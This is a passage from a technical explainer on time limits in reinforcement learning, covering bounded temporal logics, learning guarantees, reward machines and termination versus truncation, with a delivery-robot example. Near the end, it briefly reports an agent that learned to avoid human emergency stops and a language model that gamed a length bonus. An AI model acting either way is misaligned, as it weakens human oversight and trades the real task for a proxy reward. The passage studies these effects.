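Each X moves the test one position along the trace. On the short route's successful trace, ∅ ∅ {goal}, the test succeeds after two moves. On the slow route's trace, it fails because none of positions 0 to 3 contains goal. The trace ∅ ∅ {lost} ends at position 2 without reaching the goal, and the finite-trace rule for X correctly makes the formula false.

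The same rule can cause an error in the opposite requirement. A designer might write "no goal in the first three steps" as ¬goal ∧ X(¬goal ∧ X(¬goal ∧ X ¬goal)), but this formula is also false on ∅ ∅ {lost}, because the trace has no position 3. The correct negation replaces each X with ¬X¬, which is true when no next position exists.

The formula grows with k because only X counts steps. F and U put no limit on the length of a wait, so a test that reaches position k needs k nested X's. For a deadline of 100, nesting the alternatives takes 100 X's, while writing them side by side, as goal ∨ X goal ∨ XX goal and so on, takes 5,050. A limit written as a binary number is much shorter, with seven digits for 100 and twenty for a million.

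The short notation makes general questions about formulas harder to answer relative to the formulas' length. For LTL, deciding whether any trace satisfies a formula takes memory polynomial in the formula's length (the complexity class PSPACE). When time is discrete and limits are written in binary, the worst case needs exponential memory (EXPSPACE), because a few digits can stand for exponentially many nested X operators. An automaton compiled from F≤k goal must also count up to k, however short the formula is.

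### Logics with explicit bounds

Bounded LTL puts a limit on every temporal operator:

φ ::= a | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | φ ∨ φ | φ U≤k φ

φ U≤k ψ is true at position i if ψ is true at some position j from i to i + k and φ is true at every position from i to j − 1. F≤k ψ abbreviates true U≤k ψ, and G≤k ψ abbreviates ¬F≤k ¬ψ. The robot's deadline is F≤5 goal, and if it must also stay out of the lift on the way, the formula is (¬lift) U≤5 goal.

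*Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (Li, Vasile and Belta, 2016) proposes a language in which time limits are optional, and illustrates the problem with compulsory limits using a robot that puts a beer in the fridge. If every operator needs a limit, the designer has to decide how long the robot may take to open the door, place the beer and close the door. If one limit is too tight for the hardware, the robot cannot satisfy the specification, even though it can do the job and nobody minds how long it takes.

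Time window temporal logic suits tasks made of consecutive pieces. Lin, Yüksel and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Policy-Switching*, give its grammar, where s is an atomic proposition or "true":

φ ::= Hᵈ s | Hᵈ ¬s | φ ∧ φ | φ ∨ φ | ¬φ | φ · φ | [φ]^[a,b]

The formula Hᵈ s ("hold") means that s stays true for d time units. φ · ψ means that φ is completed and then ψ is completed, and [φ]^[a,b] means that φ takes place within the window from a to b. The robot's deadline is written [H⁰ goal]^[0,5]. If the robot must also wait two steps at the desk while someone takes the parcel, the formula becomes [H² goal]^[0,7], so the robot must arrive by step 5 and finish waiting by step 7.

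Metric temporal logic (MTL), which Koymans introduced, measures time instead of positions. It describes timed words, which are traces with a timestamp at each position, and its until operator carries an interval:

φ ::= a | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | φ ∨ φ | φ U_I φ

φ U_I ψ is true at a position with timestamp t if ψ is true at a later position whose timestamp t′ satisfies t′ − t ∈ I, and φ is true at every position in between. With time in seconds, F[0,60] goal gives the robot a minute. If its short route has timestamps 0, 60 and 120, the robot misses the deadline after only two steps. This is the strict form of "until", which looks only at later positions, so a robot that starts at the goal and leaves for good would fail F[0,60] goal. The non-strict form includes the present.

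Metric interval temporal logic (MITL) restricts which intervals MTL may use. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning with timed constraints for robotics motion planning*, train agents with it over discrete time, where timestamps are simply 0, 1, 2 and so on:

φ ::= true | a | φ ∧ φ | ¬φ | X φ | φ U_I φ, with I = [τ₁, τ₂] and τ₁ ≤ τ₂

Their until operator is non-strict and its time bounds are numbers of steps, so F[0,5] goal means the same as F≤5 goal. Their grammar allows τ₁ = τ₂, so it can express "at exactly step 5". MITL's original definition prohibits such intervals to solve a problem with continuous time.

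All these formulas are true or false of a single run. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) puts the probability threshold in the formula and judges states instead:

Φ ::= true | a | ¬Φ | Φ ∧ Φ | P≥p(X Φ) | P≥p(Φ U Φ) | P≥p(Φ U≤k Φ)

A state satisfies P≥p(Φ U≤k Ψ) if runs from it satisfy the step-bounded until with probability at least p. Thresholds may also use >, ≤ or <. For the robot, P≥0.9(true U≤5 goal) holds at the depot under the policy that takes the slow route and fails under the one that takes the short route. A specification for an MDP must therefore define which policies have to meet the threshold. In verification, usually every policy must meet it, so the depot does not satisfy the formula. In planning, one such policy is enough, and the recursion for V_k shows whether one exists. At the depot, one exists for a deadline of five steps, since V₅(depot) = 1 exceeds 0.9, but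 not for four, since V₄(depot) = 0.8.

Policies that succeed with probability 0.91 and 0.99 both satisfy the threshold P≥0.9, so a designer who wants the best available policy has to maximise the probability separately. PCTL has the advantage of allowing nested thresholds. For example, P≥0.99(true U≤3 P≥0.9(true U≤2 goal)) requires the robot to have at least a 0.99 probability of reaching, within three steps, a state from which it has at least a 0.9 probability of reaching the goal within two more.

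### Exact times and undecidability

Before training an agent, a designer may want to know whether a specification contradicts itself. This is the satisfiability problem, which is to decide whether any timed word satisfies the formula. *A Simple Obligation to Metric Interval Temporal Logic* (2026) considers this problem for words in which time grows without limit, so that any unit of time contains finitely many events. For MTL over continuous time, no algorithm can solve the problem in every case. This does not prevent checking one recorded run against a formula, which is much easier.

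Exact times make formulas hard to check. G(p → F=5 q) requires every p to have a q exactly five time units later. Any number of p's can occur within five units, and each needs its own q, so a checker would have to store an unlimited list of times. *The Cost of Punctuality* (Bouyer, Markey and colleagues, 2007) shows how quickly such lists can grow, using a formula that requires each event to have a pair of events starting exactly one time unit later. The number of events therefore at least doubles every unit, and after 32 units a single time unit must contain more than four billion.

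Exact copying also lets a formula describe a computation. The number of events in one time unit can represent a counter's value, and exact constraints can copy those events into the next unit, adding or removing one when the program changes the counter. *The Benefits of Relaxing Punctuality* (Alur, Feder and Henzinger, 1996) uses this kind of construction for machines with two counters. The resulting formula is satisfiable exactly when the machine can return to a chosen state infinitely often, a problem known to be undecidable. The construction needs only one exact-time operator, "exactly one time unit later".

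MITL avoids this by banning intervals that contain only a single point. A designer can't require a delay of exactly 5, but can require one between 4.9 and 5.1, or in an even narrower interval. One q can then satisfy the requirement for every p in a short stretch of time, so a fixed number of clocks can track all the pending requirements. Alur, Feder and Henzinger translate each MITL formula into a timed automaton, a finite automaton with clocks, and use it to decide whether the formula is satisfiable.

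Satisfiability for MITL is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems solvable with exponential memory. But if the formula only uses intervals that start at 0 or never end, the problem is in PSPACE, as it is for LTL, which has no time bounds. The most common timing requirements belong to this easier fragment, since an ordinary deadline has the form [0, b] and a minimum wait has the form [a, ∞).

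Designers who need exact times can instead use a digital clock, which records only ticks. "Exactly 5" means five ticks, though the true gap might be 4.1 or 5.9. *Real-time and Probabilistic Temporal Logics* (2010), an overview, lists MTL over discrete time as EXPSPACE-complete, so the undecidable case does not arise for an agent that acts in numbered steps. Finite episodes also help in principle. *Openness And Partial Adjacency In One Variable TPTL* (2024) reports that MTL satisfiability is decidable over finite timed words, but that the computation required grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials.

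A more practical remedy for episodes with a time limit is to require every interval to be finite. Bouyer and colleagues prove that satisfiability is then EXPSPACE-complete, even with exact times, and drops to PSPACE if the formula writes its limits in unary, with k symbols for a limit of k. These results hold because the formula's truth depends only on an initial stretch of the run, whose length is determined by the formula. However, the restricted logic can't express "always avoid obstacles" without an end time.

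### Requests, waits, sequences and repeats

"Answer every request within k steps" is written G(request → F≤k goal). One delivery can satisfy several requests. If requests come at steps 0 and 4 and the coffee arrives at step 8, both are on time for k = 10. On a finite trace, a request that arrives near the end can violate the formula before its deadline passes. If the episode ends at step 20, a request at step 18 counts as a violation unless the robot delivers by step 20, even though the deadline is step 28. Writing G(request → F≤k(goal ∨ Last)) instead excuses requests whose deadlines have not passed when the episode ends.

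Bacchus and colleagues already included bounded response among their examples in 1996. They expressed it with operators for the past, such as "previously" and "since", because a reward should depend on what has already happened. Their formula gives a reward whenever the goal holds and a request occurred in the last k steps. This can reward the agent several times for a single request, so they also define a version that rewards only the first goal state after it. Adding formulas together makes a graded deadline. With rewards r₁, r₂ and r₃ for responses within one, two and three steps, a response after one step receives a total of r₁ + r₂ + r₃, one after two steps receives r₂ + r₃, and one after three steps receives r₃.

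A task can set a minimum wait as well as a deadline. Suppose nobody is at the desk until step 3 and the parcel is due by step 5. The formula F[3,5] goal requires the robot to be at the goal at some step from 3 to 5, but it also allows earlier visits, so a robot that took the short route, arrived at step 2 and waited would satisfy it. Wang and colleagues treat an early visit as a violation too. The formula (¬goal) U[3,5] goal expresses this by requiring the first arrival to fall in the window.

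The same technique can express a limited form of exact timing in continuous time. The formula G(0,5) ¬goal ∧ F(0,5] goal forbids the goal before time 5 and requires it by time 5, so the next arrival comes at exactly 5, although neither interval is a single point. MITL can allow this because the formula fixes only the next arrival, so an unlimited list of pending times can't build up.

When tasks in a sequence have separate deadlines, the designer has to choose when the later clock starts. Lin and colleagues give the example of a robot that has 20 minutes to bring a customer to A and then 60 minutes to collect food from B, which they write as [H⁰ A]^[0,20] · [H⁰ B]^[0,60]. The 60 minutes begin when the first task is complete. The nested MTL formula F[0,20](A ∧ F[0,60] B) has the same effect. In F[0,20] A ∧ F[0,60] B, both deadlines run from the start, and A and B can be reached in either order.

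| Times of visits | F[0,20](A ∧ F[0,60] B) | F[0,20] A ∧ F[0,60] B |
|---|---|---|
| A at 15, B at 50 | true | true |
| A at 15, B at 70 | true | false |
| B at 10, A at 15 | false | true |

The formula (¬B) U[0,20] A ∧ F[0,60] B measures both deadlines from the start and keeps the order, but it also forbids passing through B on the way to A. Lin and colleagues also allow a delay in one part of the task to be made up in another. If the customer reaches A five minutes late, the robot may continue, but it then has 55 minutes to reach B, so the whole task ends no later than the original formula allowed.

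A recurring deadline, such as "visit the charging station at least every k steps", is roughly G F≤k charge. This formula is slightly looser because it allows k steps from the position just after a visit, so visits can be k + 1 steps apart. G F[1,k] charge limits the gap to k steps. On finite traces, G F≤k charge also forces the robot to be charging at the last position, and adding "∨ Last" inside the F removes that side effect here too.

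Fixed windows are a different requirement. "At least once in steps 0–1, again in steps 2–3, and so on" depends on whether the current step is odd or even, and LTL can't express that dependence over an unlimited run. De Giacomo and Vardi give a simpler example of this limitation: no LTLf formula can require a trace to have an even number of positions. They propose a richer logic, LDLf, which adds regular expressions and can express this requirement. If the environment labels the start of each window of k steps, an ordinary bounded-response formula is enough: G(start → F≤k−1 charge).

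### What a deadline does for learning

A deadline also affects whether an algorithm can promise to learn the task. The argument runs as follows.

1. The first k steps of a run settle whether it satisfies F≤k goal, and nothing that happens later can change the answer.
2. An LTL objective has a finite-sample learning guarantee if and only if there is some fixed H for which the first H steps always settle it.
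3. F≤k goal therefore has such a guarantee, and F goal, which no fixed number of steps always settles, does not.

The guarantee mentioned earlier, in which the number of samples cannot depend on the unknown transition probabilities, is called "probably approximately correct" (PAC). For any tolerated error ε and failure probability δ, the algorithm must produce a policy within ε of the best one with probability at least 1 − δ.

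Yang and colleagues prove the second premise with a pair of environments. The agent waits in a state with two actions. In one environment, the left action leads to the goal with probability p, the right action leads to a trap with probability p, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. The other environment swaps the actions. Until the agent has left the waiting state at least once, it has no evidence about which environment it is in, so its choice is a guess. Working out the odds gives a minimum number of samples:

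N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 0.1, this is about 1,600 samples when p is one in a thousand and 1.6 million when p is one in a million. Under F goal, the right action always succeeds in the end and the wrong one never does, however small p is. So no fixed number of samples is enough for every p. Yang and colleagues extend the construction to every LTL formula that no fixed H settles. They also ran several published LTL learning algorithms on this pair of environments, and the number of samples needed rose steeply as p fell.

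With a deadline of 5, the same environments are harmless. The right action succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁵. If p is below about 0.002, this probability is under 0.01, so even the wrong action is within ε = 0.01 of the best. If p is larger, about 800 tries from the waiting state give the agent enough chance of seeing where an action leads. As under discounted LTL, the agent can ignore events too rare to change the success probability by more than ε.

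The first premise excludes some formulas that contain deadlines. G(request → F≤k goal) is one, because on an infinite trace no finite number of steps can prove that the robot will answer every future request in time. The recurring deadline G F≤k charge is excluded for the same reason. Bounding the outer operator as well, as in G≤H(request → F≤k goal), brings the first formula under the guarantee, because the first H + k steps determine whether it holds. Learning may still require many samples, since the number can grow with the deadline and the guarantee covers even a deadline of a million steps.

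The "only if" in the second premise applies to LTL objectives, where a run scores either 1 or 0. For objectives with intermediate scores, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) prove in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* that a weaker condition is enough: for every ε, there is some H such that runs with the same first H steps have scores within ε of each other. Discounted reward, geometric LTL and reward machines with discounting all meet this condition. If the only scores are 0 and 1, scores within ε of each other are equal whenever ε is less than 1, so the condition becomes the one about a fixed H.

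Unbounded "eventually" can still have weaker guarantees. If the agent knows the smallest non-zero transition probability in the environment, PAC algorithms for F goals exist, because that number limits how rare an important event can be. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda et al., 2026) presents an algorithm that guesses this number. At stage n, the algorithm assumes that the smallest probability is at least 1/2ⁿ, and aims for an error of at most 1/2ⁿ with a failure probability of at most 1/2ⁿ. After enough stages, the guess is low enough to be correct, and the permitted error is smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best, so any policy within that error is optimal. The failure probabilities add up to a finite number, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail, and after some stage every policy the algorithm produces is optimal.

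This recovers optimality in the limit for F goal, which is stronger than convergence to the best value. There is still no finite-sample guarantee, because the stage at which the policies become optimal depends on the unknown probabilities. For the delivery robot with no deadline, the smallest probability is 0.2 and the slow route beats the short one by 0.2, so stage 3, with 1/2³ = 0.125, meets both conditions. An agent that doesn't know those numbers can't tell that it has reached that stage. In tests on nine standard verification benchmarks, the policies settled at a median of stage 2. On one of them, a model of philosophers sharing forks, the algorithm's upper and lower bounds on the success probability began to converge only around stage 16, long after it had found the right policy.

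## Automata that count the remaining steps

Under a deadline, the right action in a given place can change as the budget runs down, as it does for the delivery robot at the depot:

- With 5 steps left, it should take the slow route, which is certain to succeed.
- With 4 steps left, it should take the short route, because the slow one arrives too late.

Suppose the deadline is 5 steps and loading the parcel uses up one of them in half of all runs. A policy based only on the robot's position must choose a route the same way whether 4 or 5 steps remain. Always taking the slow route succeeds half the time, always taking the short route succeeds 80 percent of the time, and choosing between them at random gives a success rate in between. A policy that also uses the number of remaining steps can take the slow route when 5 remain and the short route when 4 remain, which succeeds with probability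 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9.

*Decisiveness for countable MDPs and insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs* (2020) proves that, when the robot has finitely many actions to choose from, a deterministic policy is enough for an objective with a step limit. The robot only has to remember the number of steps left, which a small automaton can count.

### Compiling the deadline

A deterministic finite automaton has a finite set of states and exactly one next state for each pair of current state and label. It accepts a finite trace if it is in an accepting state when the trace ends. For F≤4 goal, the automaton starts in state 4 and reads one label after each of the robot's moves.

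| State | Meaning | Next state if the label contains "goal" | Next state otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 steps left | accept | 3 |
| 3 | 3 steps left | accept | 2 |
| 2 | 2 steps left | accept | 1 |
| 1 | 1 step left | accept | fail |
| accept | reached the goal in time | accept | accept |
| fail | the deadline has passed | fail | fail |

On the slow route, the automaton goes through 3, 2 and 1 to "fail", and the robot's arrival at step 5 changes nothing. A successful trip on the short route takes it from 4 to 3 to "accept". If the robot gets lost, the trace ends in state 2, which is not accepting, so the automaton rejects the trace although the deadline has not passed. (This automaton skips the label of the starting state. If the robot could start at the goal, it would need one more state to read that label first.)

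The smallest automaton for a deadline of k steps has k + 2 states. If one state represented both "3 steps left" and "2 steps left", the automaton would treat a robot that arrives three steps later the same way in both cases, although it is on time in the first and late in the second. *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues) lists translations to automata from several temporal logics, including LTLf. In the worst case, the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, so a simple deadline needs comparatively few states.

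### The product with the environment

The product runs the automaton alongside the robot. Its states are pairs (s, q) of an environment state and an automaton state. Writing δ(q, L(s′)) for the state that the automaton enters from q on reading the label of s′, the probability of moving from (s, q) to (s′, q′) under action a is

T(s, a, s′) if q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise.

Only the environment's transitions are random, and the automaton updates deterministically in response. The robot's MDP has eight states: the depot, four corridors on the slow route, a midpoint on the short route, the goal and the lost state. Combining these with the six automaton states gives 48 pairs, but the robot can reach only a few of them.

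| Route | Path through the product | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | (depot, 4) → (corridor 1, 3) → (corridor 2, 2) → (corridor 3, 1) → (corridor 4, fail) | 0 |
| Short, arrives | (depot, 4) → (midpoint, 3) → (goal, accept) | 1 |
| Short, lost | (depot, 4) → (midpoint, 3) → (lost, 2) | 0 |

If the slow run continues for one more step, it ends in (goal, fail). The goal therefore appears in two different product states, and an ordinary reward function can assign a reward of 1 to one and 0 to the other, which it could not do when the state recorded only the robot's position.

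Let the reward be 1 when the automaton enters "accept" and 0 at every other step. As with a reward paid at a fixed horizon, the expected undiscounted return then equals the satisfaction probability:

E[return] = Pr(τ ≤ k)

where τ is again the number of steps the agent takes to reach the goal. The agent needs no memory beyond the product state: Adalat and Belardinelli prove for their own monitors that a policy depending only on the current product state is enough. In the original environment, that policy is one with a finite memory, in which the robot carries the counter along.

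The equality holds only if the reward is given once. Camacho and colleagues give the reward at every step on which the automaton lands in an accepting state, so a robot whose automaton stays in "accept" for three more steps would collect three more rewards. In their coffee example, they prevent this by adding a clause to the formula that allows the agent to reach the office with coffee only at the last moment of the trace. A simpler way to prevent it is to end the episode when the automaton first reaches an accepting state.

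Discounting breaks the equality, because a successful run now returns γ^τ and the agent maximises E[γ^τ · 1(τ ≤ k)]. Under the interpretation of γ that Ribera Borrell and colleagues trace to Derman, this expectation is the probability of meeting both the fixed deadline and a random geometric one. With k = 5, the robot therefore still takes the wrong route whenever γ is below the earlier threshold of 0.928.

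*Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate, 2023) gives a partial fix for LTL formulas, using a product with automata that read infinite traces. It proves that, for some discount factor close enough to 1, a policy that maximises the discounted return also maximises the satisfaction probability, but the theorem does not give a value that works for an unknown environment. The paper also suggests discounting only on steps that give a reward and setting γ = 1 on all others. For the robot, this restores the right ranking because arriving at step 5 is then worth as much as arriving at step 2.

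### The same task as a reward machine

A reward machine combines the automaton and the rewards in one object. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define a simple reward machine by five components:

- a finite set U of states
- a starting state u₀ in U
- a set of terminal states, which end the task
- a transition function δᵤ, where δᵤ(u, σ) is the next state after reading the label σ in state u
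- a reward function δᵣ, where δᵣ(u, σ) is the reward for that transition

For F≤4 goal, U is {4, 3, 2, 1}, u₀ is 4, the terminal states are "accept" and "fail", and δᵤ follows the table above. The reward δᵣ(u, σ) is 1 if σ contains "goal" and 0 otherwise. In the general definition, the automaton outputs a function r(s, a, s′) in each state instead of a number, which lets a designer add, for example, a penalty for battery use that depends on the action.

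A soft deadline needs no extra states, because the machine can give a reward of 1 for an arrival from state 4 or 3 and 0.5 for an arrival from state 2 or 1. A designer can also write several formulas, each with its own reward, and merge their automata using the construction of Camacho and colleagues. The merged machine has at most as many states as the product of the separate counts, and for deadlines it has far fewer because the counters count down together. For deadlines of 2 and 4 steps, the bound is 4 × 6 = 24, but only 7 states of the merged machine are reachable.

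A reward machine has finitely many states, so it can count up to any fixed number of steps k, however large, but it cannot count without limit. For example, it cannot express "return in no more steps than the outward trip took" if the outward trip can be arbitrarily long. Deadlines in seconds require a clock with guards and resets instead.

### What the counter costs

If the environment has |S| states, the product has at most |S| × (k + 2) states. A task with its own automaton of m states, such as "collect the parcel, then deliver it", raises the bound to |S| × m × (k + 2). With |A| actions, a learner that stores a value for every state and action needs |S| × |A| × k numbers, because terminal states need no entries. In a building with 1,000 positions and 4 actions, the learner stores 4,000 numbers without a deadline and 400,000 with a deadline of 100 steps. The recursion for V_k fills the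 same kind of table when the transition probabilities are known.

In Hasanbeig and colleagues' method, the agent tracks only the automaton's current state and updates it after reading each label, instead of building the product in advance. This saves memory, but in principle the agent must still try every action in every product state, and with a long deadline most of those states differ only in the counter's value.

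Sharing experience reduces the number of trials. Suppose the robot moves from the midpoint to the goal with 3 steps left. The move would have had the same odds with 1, 2 or 4 steps left, because the building does not react to the deadline. The robot can therefore update its estimates for all four counter values. In Q-learning, which estimates the value q of each action from experience, one real move from s to s′ changes q(s, j, a) for every j from 1 to k. Each estimate moves towards

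1, if s′ is the goal

0, if s′ is not the goal and j = 1

γ · max over a′ of q(s′, j − 1, a′), otherwise.

Toro Icarte and colleagues introduce this technique for reward machines in general and call it "counterfactual experiences". They prove that Q-learning still converges to an optimal policy, because imagined moves have the same transition probabilities as real ones. The technique takes more computation, with one update per machine state for each real move, but the table stays the same size.

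Their experiments suggest when sharing experience helps. In one, a simulated running robot had to go back and forth between two points as often as it could in 1,000 steps. With sharing, it averaged 9 laps by the end of training. Without sharing, the same algorithm was no better than a random policy after 30 million steps, which took more than three days of computing. In a second task, the robot had to pass four markers in order before reaching a fifth, which alone gave the large reward. Sharing helped only a little, because a robot that never reaches the last marker produces no successful experience to share. A step counter resembles the first task more than the second. One arrival at the goal counts as a success for every counter value, and if training runs continue past the deadline, even a late arrival counts this way.

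The method fails if the environment depends on the time. If the lift stops running when two steps remain, a ride taken with four steps left cannot show what happens with two. Pardo and colleagues distinguish their work on this point from a 1997 algorithm by Harada, which also updated many time values at once.

### Agents that see the remaining time

Large problems have too many states for a table, so a neural network estimates the values instead, and the counter becomes one more number in its input. Pardo and colleagues established this practice in deep reinforcement learning with a study first circulated in 2017, and called it time-awareness. They credit Harada with the first demonstration in reinforcement learning and note that planning methods for known environments had long treated the remaining time as part of the state.

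One small example has two states, A and B. The agent starts in A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to B for a reward of 1. It cannot leave B, and every further step there gives a reward of -1. In a ten-step episode, the best plan is to stay in A for nine steps and jump on the tenth, for a total reward of 1. An agent that cannot tell the tenth step from the first does best by never jumping.

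Missing time information can also spoil learning where the best policy does not need it. In their grid world, one corner pays 50 and the opposite corner 20, each move costs 1, and the episode ends after three steps. The agent should walk to a corner that is within reach and otherwise stand still, and its starting position tells it which. A Q-learner without the clock nevertheless learned to set off for corners it could not reach. It sees the episode end after a third of its moves, apparently at random, so it estimates the value of a cell from the value v′ of its best neighbour as

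v = ⅔ (γv′ − 1) + ⅓ (−1)

A cell next to the larger reward has a value of 49. With γ = 0.99, the formula gives about 31 for a cell two moves away, 20 at three moves and 12 at four, although an agent four moves away can earn nothing in three steps. Value spreads one cell at a time, even to cells from which the agent cannot reach the goal in time. In those cells, the learner with a separate table for each remaining time learned to stand still.

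The main experiment compared two versions of PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common algorithm that trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate values. One received the usual observations, and the other also received the remaining time, scaled to between −1 and 1. The researchers trained both on 19 simulated robot-control tasks with 10 random seeds each. The limit was 1,000 steps in every task except a reaching task, where it was 50. They repeated the comparison with γ = 0.99 and γ = 1.

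The time-aware version did better on several tasks, and the gap was largest with γ = 1, where the standard version's performance often collapsed. With γ = 0.99, the two often performed similarly at first, but then the standard version stopped improving. Pardo and colleagues attribute this plateau to the agent's own progress. A walking robot that falls early never reaches the time limit, but once it learns to stay upright, its episodes begin to end at a limit it cannot observe. The results are learning curves, with no single figure for the size of the gain.

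In a pole-balancing task with 1,000 steps, the expected remaining reward falls as the episode goes on. The time-aware value network learned this decline, while the standard one slowly settled on a constant estimate. In the queue of cars, time-aware PPO learned to switch between queueing and overtaking according to the remaining time. Standard PPO learned a fixed pattern for each position, and the pattern differed between random seeds.

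Agents without a clock often still perform quite well, and Pardo and colleagues give several reasons. The time limit may be so long that the agent rarely reaches it, a strong discount may hide the agent's confusion about how much time remains, or an observation such as distance travelled may reveal the time. A memory of past observations can also help.

Language models can keep such a memory in their text, but this does not make them track time reliably. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) had models negotiate under a time limit, with 100 negotiations for each combination of model, deadline and condition. Models that were told the total time at the start and saw the remaining seconds at every turn did better than models told only the total. Further conditions repeated the total at every turn, or told the models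 to estimate the time themselves, to test whether a reminder or an instruction could explain the advantage. *AgentTime* (2026) observes that an agent can remember everything that happened and still misjudge how long it took.

### A missed deadline and a training cut-off

Designers also limit the length of episodes for reasons unrelated to the task. A robot that wanders in circles wastes computing time, and frequent restarts give it more varied experience. Such a cut-off ends the episode as a deadline does, but reaching it doesn't mean the robot has succeeded or failed at the task.

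The difference matters because most algorithms learn by bootstrapping, which means that they use the estimated value of the next state to update the estimate for the current one. Pardo and colleagues give a separate update target for each case. If the deadline belongs to the task, the target is

r, when the episode ends for any reason

r + γ · v(s′, j − 1), otherwise

with j steps left before the move. If the limit exists only for training, the target is

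r, when the task itself ends

r + γ · v(s′), otherwise, including at the cut-off.

Confusing a deadline with a simulator's time limit changes the delivery robot's route. Suppose there is no deadline, but the simulator restarts every episode after 4 steps. A robot on the slow route is then in the fourth corridor, one step from the goal. If the program records a value of 0 for what follows, the slow route appears worthless and the robot learns to take the short one, as if the task had a deadline of 4. If there is a real deadline of 4 but the program keeps bootstrapping, it counts the reward for a delivery at step 5, so the robot takes the slow route and is late every time.

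Bootstrapping at the cut-off helps only if the value estimate there is accurate. A robot that always starts at the depot and restarts after 4 steps never goes beyond the fourth corridor, so it has no experience of the rewards there. Pardo and colleagues therefore recommend varying the starting states. With targets that bootstrap at the cut-off, a simulated hopping robot trained in episodes of only 200 steps learned to keep hopping for at least a million.

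Gym, long the standard library for reinforcement-learning environments, made the mistake easy because it reported the end of an episode with a single signal, "done", and put the reason in a separate field that many programmers overlooked. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that in July 2022 only one of the top four search results for a tutorial on the DQN algorithm handled termination and truncation correctly. From version 0.26, Gym and its successor Gymnasium return two signals, "terminated" and "truncated". The developers rejected a backward-compatible design because old programs would have kept ignoring the difference without any error message.

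*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the distinction between termination and truncation with a race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish terminates the episode, the best driver may cross the line in a way that would lead to a crash a moment later. If the finish only truncates it, the agent learns to drive as though the race continued, which is safer and slower. The library's standard time-limit wrapper truncates the episode, so a designer who uses it to enforce a deadline that belongs to the task would get the wrong update. Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* classes such a deadline as a termination and requires the observation to include the remaining time.

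Studies disagree about how much the correction matters. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) tested it with TD3, an algorithm that learns from stored experience, and found significant improvements in simulated walking and running, especially for the two robots that reached the time limit most often. Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, trained more than 250,000 agents on five similar tasks and saw no effect. They suspect that their limit of 1,000 steps was too long for the correction to matter, and with γ = 0.99 a reward 1,000 steps away has a weight of only about 0.00004. But *Learning to Locomote* used environments with the same limit, so the difference in algorithms may also have contributed. Andrychowicz and colleagues trained on fresh experience, whereas Pardo and colleagues argue that mishandled limits are especially harmful to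 agents that replay old experience, because the states in which agents reach the limit change as their behaviour changes.

By 2026 the distinction was routine. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as standard practice, and *rl-triton* (2026), a library of fast training routines for graphics processors, implements both cases. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) instead runs each episode past its nominal end until discounting makes the remaining rewards negligible. If rewards are at most 1 and γ = 0.99, keeping the error below 0.1 takes 688 extra steps.

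The choice between termination and truncation also arises when a person stops the robot. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) let an expert press an emergency stop during an episode and treated the stop as a truncation. When the researchers treated it as a termination, the agent learned to put avoiding interventions above everything else and its success rate collapsed, even with the added reward fixed at zero.

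For language models that reason in text, a maximum answer length can be a budget the model must respect in use or only a way to save memory. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) notes that an unfinished answer normally scores 0 even if the model would have got it right, which is correct only if the limit is a budget. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, some 40 percent of answers were unfinished at the start of training. *DAPO* (2025) found that punishing unfinished answers adds noise, since sound reasoning can be penalized merely for its length, and tried leaving them out of the update. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found that leaving them out helps at short limits, but at 32,000 tokens the model trained with the penalty did better by 1.2 to 2.9 points on four benchmark scores. A likely reason, reported in *Part I* (2025), a comparison of training techniques for reasoning models,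 is that the answers that still exceed a high limit are mostly unproductive.

### Learning from a single payment

Even with a correct product and correct update targets, the agent receives at most one reward per episode. If reaching the goal takes ten correct choices in a row among four actions, an agent that acts at random succeeds about once in a million attempts. A longer deadline makes a nearby goal easier to find, so the problem arises in tasks that need a large k. Credit also spreads slowly after the first success. A simple Q-learner that updates each move as it happens learns only the value of the last move from the first success, the one before it from the second, and so on, so credit takes 100 successes to reach the start of a 100-step route.

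*DLER* (2025) reports a case from language models trained with a limit on answer length. For a substantial fraction of the training questions, all 16 attempts earned no reward, mainly because they were all too long. The remaining questions, which the model could already answer briefly, came to dominate the training. The model's answers settled at about 2,000 tokens, although the limit was 4,000.

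The obvious remedy, a reward for progress, can change which policy is best. If the delivery robot has a deadline of 5 and gets a bonus of 0.3 for reaching the midpoint of the short route, that route earns 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 on average and beats the slow route's 1, even though it is still less likely to succeed. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) reports the same problem in a language model trained with a previously proposed bonus proportional to answer length, which was meant to encourage longer reasoning. By training step 54, 52.9 percent of answers exceeded the length limit, and accuracy suffered badly.

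Potential-based shaping avoids this. The designer chooses a function Φ, the potential, that gives each state a number, and replaces the reward r for a move from s to s′ with

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

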